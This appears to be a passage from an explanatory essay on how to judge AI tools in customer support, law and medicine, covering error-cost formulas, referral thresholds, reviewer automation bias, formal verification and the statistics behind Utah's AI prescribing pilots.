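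*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent and more worrying result for the best workers. In early 2024, Alibaba randomly gave some support agents on its shopping site Taobao an assistant that diagnosed customers' problems and suggested replies. On average, these agents identified the problem 7.9 per cent faster, and their ratings rose by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. Customers were just as likely as before to come back with the same problem within three days.

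The effect varied widely among agents. Access to the assistant raised the ratings of the weakest fifth by 0.81 points and lowered those of the best fifth by 0.28. The best agents' customers also came back to customer service slightly more often, although these agents used the assistant in only 18 per cent of their chats, compared with 39 per cent for the weakest. Alibaba's agents handle several chats at once, and when the best ones used the assistant, they spent longer away from the customer's chat and replied more slowly later on.

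Luck may explain some of the difference in ratings. The researchers sorted agents by their ratings over the previous four weeks. Agents who have had an unlucky month tend to recover with or without an assistant, and lucky ones tend to slip back. Comparing agents with similarly rated ones in the control group would remove this effect, but the study's basic equation makes the same daily adjustments for all agents. Among agents with the assistant, ratings for the weakest fifth rose by 0.80 points between the two months, nearly the same as the effect the researchers attribute to the assistant. The best agents' slower replies are harder to explain this way. All the agents had also been in the job for less than a year, so the best were talented beginners.

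Evidence from the professions is more limited. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) describes a study in which two AI tools, one of them OpenAI's o1-preview, improved the quality of legal work on most tasks tested. It also cites a 2024 study of 11 occupations in Denmark, in which chatbot users reported saving only about 2.8 per cent of their working hours. In the trial with American physicians, access to GPT-5.4 raised scores modestly, and the doctors left out many of its good suggestions.

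In customer support, AI assistance still seems to help the weakest workers most, but the Alibaba data predate the models of late 2026. As models improve, their advice becomes better than what more of their users could produce alone, so the gains should spread to higher-skilled workers if they accept the advice when it is right. None of these studies shows whether that has happened among doctors or lawyers.

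### Sorting tasks by their worst error

A rough formula helps to decide which tasks to hand over:

expected harm per case = chance of an error × chance that nobody catches it × cost that remains after any repair

A tool that makes many errors can still be safe if a person reviews its work, as in the handling of warranty claims. In *Claim Automation using Large Language Model*, Mo, Quan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on past claims to draft a repair from a customer's complaint and its cause. In about 80 per cent of the cases they evaluated, the draft was nearly identical to what the company had done. This is an imperfect measure of accuracy, because the company's decision could have been wrong and a different draft could have been right. Suppose that 20 per cent of drafts are wrong, the employee who approves claims catches nine in ten of those, and each remaining mistake does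 5 units of harm. The expected harm is then 0.1 units per claim.

A chatbot that gives patients unchecked medical advice might make an error that does 1,000 units of harm once in 1,000 conversations. By the same formula, its expected harm is 1 unit per conversation, ten times that of the warranty tool.

| Task | Worst error | Can someone catch it in time? | Can someone repair the damage? | Sensible use |
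|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting a warranty repair | The wrong repair | Yes, before approving the claim | Usually | The model drafts every claim |
| Citing cases in a brief | A false authority before a judge | Yes, by reading the cases | Only partly, after filing | A lawyer reads every cited case |
| Prescribing for mild acne | A bad reaction or a missed disease | Sometimes | Usually, by changing the treatment | Gradual release with follow-up |
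| Planning care for a complex patient | A missing test | Seldom, from the plan alone | Often not | The doctor makes a separate list first |
| Advising someone with chest pain | Death | No, if the patient is alone | No | Fixed emergency rules override the model |

These categories apply to tasks, and most jobs include several kinds of task. A lawyer can safely have a model suggest search terms and then discard the bad ones, but should not rely on the model alone to calculate an appeal deadline. How a firm uses the output matters as much as the subject. A model's summary of a contract is low-risk if a lawyer is about to read the contract, but much riskier if the lawyer reads only the summary.

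### Passing uncertain cases to a person

A system can avoid some errors by declining to answer and passing the case to a person, which engineers call escalation. Pan and colleagues argue that escalation should count as a success when the system detects that its reasoning is incomplete. But escalation takes someone's time, so a hospital has to decide how confident the system must be to answer alone.

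Suppose that a wrong answer counts as a loss of 50 units and a referral as a loss of 1 unit, for the nurse's time. If the system is right with probability *p*, the expected loss from answering is 50(1 − *p*). That is less than 1 when *p* is above 98 per cent, so 98 per cent is the threshold for answering rather than referring.

Suppose also that 1,000 patients fall into three groups. The system is 99.5 per cent likely to be right about each of 700 patients, 95 per cent for each of another 200 and 70 per cent for each of the last 100. If it answers for everyone, it makes 43.5 errors on average, for a loss of 2,175 units. With the 98 per cent threshold, it answers only for the 700 and makes 3.5 errors on average. Those errors add 175 units and the 300 referrals add 300, for a total loss of 475. Referring everyone would result in a loss of 1,000.

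This calculation assumes that the nurse is never wrong. If the nurse is wrong 4 per cent of the time, the average loss from each referral is 3 units instead of 1, because 4 per cent of 50 adds 2. The threshold falls to 94 per cent, and the system should also answer the 200 patients in the middle group.

The weak point is the system's estimate of its own accuracy. If it is actually right about only 97 per cent of the 700 patients, it makes 21 errors instead of 3.5, and the threshold catches none of them. In the tests of medical chatbots, stated confidence was a poor guide to which answers were wrong.

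Fixed rules avoid this problem because they don't rely on the model to notice its own uncertainty. Doctronic runs an AI system in Utah that renews existing prescriptions. Medical Economics' *Utah lets AI refill chronic prescriptions in state-backed pilot program* (2026) reports that the programme excludes high-risk drugs and the system sends uncertain cases to clinicians. The exclusion applies however confident the model is. But such rules only cover dangers that someone has anticipated.

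### Asking a second model

A second model would be a powerful check if its errors were independent of the first model's. Suppose each model is wrong in 2 per cent of 10,000 cases, and the second catches every error it doesn't make itself. If their errors are independent, only four go uncaught. If the second model shares half of the first one's errors, 100 go uncaught.

Results from 2026 suggest that models share many errors. On the five difficult medical cases described earlier, three models missed the same 55 of the 108 most important points. If each model had missed as many points as it did, but independently of the others, all three would have missed only 25 to 29 of the same points. The researchers picked cases on which the models did badly, so the figure may not hold for ordinary patients. But Google's test of easy questions also found prompts that nearly every model got wrong.

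Copies of one model are even worse checks, because they tend to fail on the same cases. Pan and colleagues also describe a theoretical result about chains of agents that pass work along without receiving new information. Such a chain can at best match a single ideal decision-maker with the same information, and each handover can lose some of that information.

A checker is more useful if it has information the first model didn't have, such as the text of the cited case or a new blood test result. In the Stanford study of questions to specialists, a reviewing model from another company helped only slightly more than a model reviewing its own work. Disagreement between two models is a good reason to have a person review the answer, but agreement is much weaker evidence that the answer is right, because both models can make the same mistake.

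### Relying on professional review

Most professions plan to keep a person responsible for the final decision, which works only if that person still looks for mistakes. Research by Dell'Acqua in 2022, summarised by Ni and colleagues, found that workers often make less effort as an AI tool improves, a pattern known as "falling asleep at the wheel". Other experiments show automation bias, the tendency to give too much weight to a system's predictions, especially when the system appears accurate.

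Because of automation bias, a more accurate model doesn't always make the combination of model and reviewer safer. In a hypothetical example, a model makes ten mistakes in 1,000 reports and an alert reviewer catches nine of them, so one gets through. A new version makes only two mistakes in 1,000 reports, but the reviewer, who hasn't seen an error for weeks, has begun to skim and catches only 40 per cent. An average of 1.2 mistakes now get through, slightly more than before.

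People can also trust a system too little. Ni and colleagues cite work in which people abandoned algorithms after minor mistakes or overrode good recommendations in favour of their own expertise. The physicians who left out GPT-5.4's suggestions may have done the same. Simply telling reviewers to be more sceptical could make this distrust worse.

A hospital can test its reviewers by planting known errors in the reports and counting how many they find. If they find 12 of 20, the hospital should expect them to miss many real errors too. Reviewers can also write down their own plan before they see the model's. That makes omissions easier to notice and lets them combine their ideas with the model's, which would have raised scores in the physician trial. But it takes more time, and hospitals usually buy the model to save time.

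Reviewers also need a way to learn the job. *Notes on a World with Generative AI* (Askitas, 2025) argues that language models might break the "developmental ladders" by which people become experts. A young lawyer who reads 50 leases learns to recognize an unusual clause. If a model reads the leases instead, in ten years the firm may have nobody who can tell when the model has missed such a clause.

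Askitas offers an argument without measurements, and the essay's claim that language models can't produce ideas that nobody has expressed is hard to reconcile with the mathematical results of late 2026. The concern about training doesn't depend on that claim, and better models make it more pressing because they can take over more of the junior work. The Alibaba experiment doesn't resolve this concern, since higher ratings with an assistant don't show that the agents learned anything they could use without it. A firm can reserve some work for trainees to do unaided, but that work will take longer.

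### Proving that software meets a requirement

When people can state a software requirement exactly, formal verification offers a stronger safeguard. It is a mathematical proof, which a computer can check, that a program has a certain property. These proofs used to take experts years, so few projects attempted them. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude, in a collaboration with the company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

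The work started from fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs to try to make it crash. Even a billion such inputs cover only a tiny fraction of the possibilities, whereas a proof covers every input within its stated limits. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs apply to 239 test entry points, to inputs smaller than 64 megabytes, and to a mathematical model of one type of processor running Linux. They show that the tested programs finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, but not that the programs calculate the right answer.

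A flaw can also lie in a part that the proof assumes is correct. Symbolic Software (2026) criticised the developers of a formally verified cryptographic library for playing down a lower-layer bug that had caused wrong outputs. Gunton, writing on an Ethereum Foundation site, describes gaps found after a similar project had verified the core components of SP1 Hypercube, a system for proving that programs ran correctly. Bhargavan, a specialist in the field, therefore recommends in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026) that developers publish exactly what they proved and what they assumed.

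Writing down the right requirement may now be harder than proving that it is met. The company Succinct used Claude to formalise a cryptography paper. *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that the definitions and theorem statements took more human effort than the proofs. People have to read every line of those definitions and statements, because a valid proof is useless if it proves the wrong statement.

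A hospital could use such methods to prove that a drug pump's software never exceeds a set dose, and a law firm could use them to prove that a program counts the days to a deadline according to a written rule. The proofs would not show whether the patient needs the drug or whether the lawyer has chosen the right rule. Nobody can define "the right treatment for this patient" precisely enough for a proof checker.

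### How much testing a rare failure demands

For most medical and legal advice, the alternative to proof is testing. Suppose a system fails with probability *p* in each case and the cases are independent. The chance that it gets through *n* cases without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out a failure rate if it would produce a clean record less than 5 per cent of the time. Setting the formula equal to 0.05 gives, very nearly,

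p = 3/n

A system that handles 300 cases without a failure has evidence to support a failure rate below 1 per cent. Supporting a rate below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases without a failure, or about 47,000 if the system fails once.

These have to be real failures that somebody would notice. If the reviewers catch only half of them, a clean record in *n* cases supports a failure rate below 6/*n*, and the test needs 60,000 cases. The cases also have to resemble the ones the system will handle. According to Deseret News (2026), Doctronic gave regulators a comparison between its system and human clinicians on 500 urgent care cases. Good results in urgent care would be weak evidence of how well the system renews prescriptions for blood pressure tablets. A referee also pointed out about the ChatGPT Health experiment that small variations of one case don't count as separate patients.

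Testing a chatbot on rare dangers deliberately takes far fewer cases than testing it on a random sample of users. Suppose 1 per cent of users have an emergency. If the chatbot recognises all 3,000 emergencies in a test, that supports a miss rate below one in 1,000 emergencies, or one missed emergency per 100,000 users. A random sample would need 300,000 users to support the same conclusion. Deliberate testing works only for dangers that the testers think to include, and only if the test emergencies are as hard to recognise as real ones.

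A system that passes the test may need testing again, because Pan and colleagues warn that evidence about a system may no longer apply when its model, documents, instructions or tools change. In their example, a maintenance assistant finds an outdated procedure and the model presents it as current. The technician follows it, and the repair goes wrong although no single component obviously failed. A test of the model alone would miss that error, so a hospital should test the whole system its staff will use and repeat the affected parts of the test after each update. If the supplier changes the model every few months, the hospital may never collect 30,000 cases on one version.

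### Utah's acne prescriptions

On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health announced that Utah had authorised it to let an AI system issue initial prescriptions for acne. Adults fill in a questionnaire, scan their face with a phone and get a treatment plan within about 15 minutes. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes three stages of physician review. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently review and approve every prescription before the patient receives it. In the second stage, with up to 500 patients, the system prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. In the last stage, physicians review a 10 per cent sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation.

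To move to the next stage, the system must agree with the physicians 95 per cent of the time and cause no serious adverse events, and the state must approve in writing. The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight.

Reviews of 500 patients will almost certainly reveal a common problem. If the system makes a particular mistake with one patient in 100, the chance that the mistake will appear at least once is over 99 per cent. The reviews can also show whether the questionnaire confuses people and how often physicians would have chosen another treatment.

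A study of 500 patients can't show that serious harm is rare. Recording no serious events would only support a rate below 0.6 per cent, or about one in 170. A system that seriously harmed one patient in 1,000 would still have a 61 per cent chance of causing no serious events in the study, and one that harmed one in 10,000 would have a 95 per cent chance. Some harm could also appear too late for the study to count, for example if the system mistook another skin disease for acne and the patient found out a year later.

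The agreement target allows 25 disagreements in 500 cases, and one dangerous prescription would lower the score only as much as a harmless difference of opinion. Physicians who see the system's prescription first may also approve choices they wouldn't have made themselves. In a stricter test, they would examine the patient's answers and photographs and write their own prescription before seeing the system's.

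In the last stage, sampling will miss many rare mistakes. If the system makes ten dangerous errors among 10,000 patients, a random 10 per cent sample has a 35 per cent chance of containing none of them. Reviewing every side effect helps only when someone has noticed and reported it.

For acne, these limits are probably acceptable. The company calls the condition "well understood, low risk", patients can message a physician at any time, and most bad choices do little lasting damage. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also bars the company from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm, and allows outside auditors to check its statistics. The agreement lasts 12 months and isn't a state endorsement. Good results with acne wouldn't justify letting the same system prescribe blood thinners, because a mistake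 could kill a patient before the weekly review.

Utah's earlier pilot with Doctronic is riskier. It allows AI to renew prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as diabetes and depression. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that physicians check the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. Even if they found no serious failures in all 1,250, that would support only the claim that the serious failure rate is below about one in 400.

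In April 2026, Utah's Medical Licensing Board urged officials to suspend that pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that physicians were still approving every renewal and that reviewers rated the risk of each disagreement between the system and a clinician. These ratings are more informative than an agreement rate alone. Hooper Lundy reports that the incidents so far ranged from no risk to "minor-to-moderate" risk. That is reassuring about frequent errors, but there are too few early cases to learn much about rare, severe ones.

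### When there is no specialist to ask

Keeping a tool out of use until it has passed 30,000 cases also harms patients. This harm is harder to count because nobody records the advice a patient didn't get. The Utah Department of Commerce defends its programme partly on these grounds. It cites official shortages of mental health providers in most of the state's counties, which affect up to 500,000 residents. In the Stanford study of questions to specialists, doing nothing was riskier than following the advice of any model tested.

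A tool that saves lives in one place can lead to more deaths in another. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 patients have a serious but treatable illness. In a remote district where 40 of them now get treatment in time, a tool that identified 80 would help 40 more. The district would be better off even if the tool seriously harmed five healthy people. In a city where doctors already identify 95, replacing the doctors with the tool would leave 15 more people untreated and also harm five healthy people.

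A shortage of doctors also changes when the system should refer a patient. The earlier calculation counted a referral as a loss of 1 unit, and the system needed to be 98 per cent sure before it answered. If the nearest doctor is two days away and many patients never make the journey, a referral might count as a loss of 20 units. The threshold then falls to 60 per cent, so the system should give advice even when it is only 70 per cent likely to be right. It should also tell patients how uncertain the advice is and which symptoms make the journey worth it.

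A shortage of doctors is a weaker argument for a tool when the people who use it aren't the ones without a doctor. A cheap acne app may attract mostly city residents who would otherwise have seen a dermatologist. A chatbot can also stop someone from making a journey to a doctor that would have saved their life, and a health authority may treat it as a reason not to hire doctors. Rates of agreement with physicians don't measure these effects. If a health authority can't introduce a tool everywhere at once, it could choose the first districts at random and compare their deaths and untreated illness with those in the districts still waiting.
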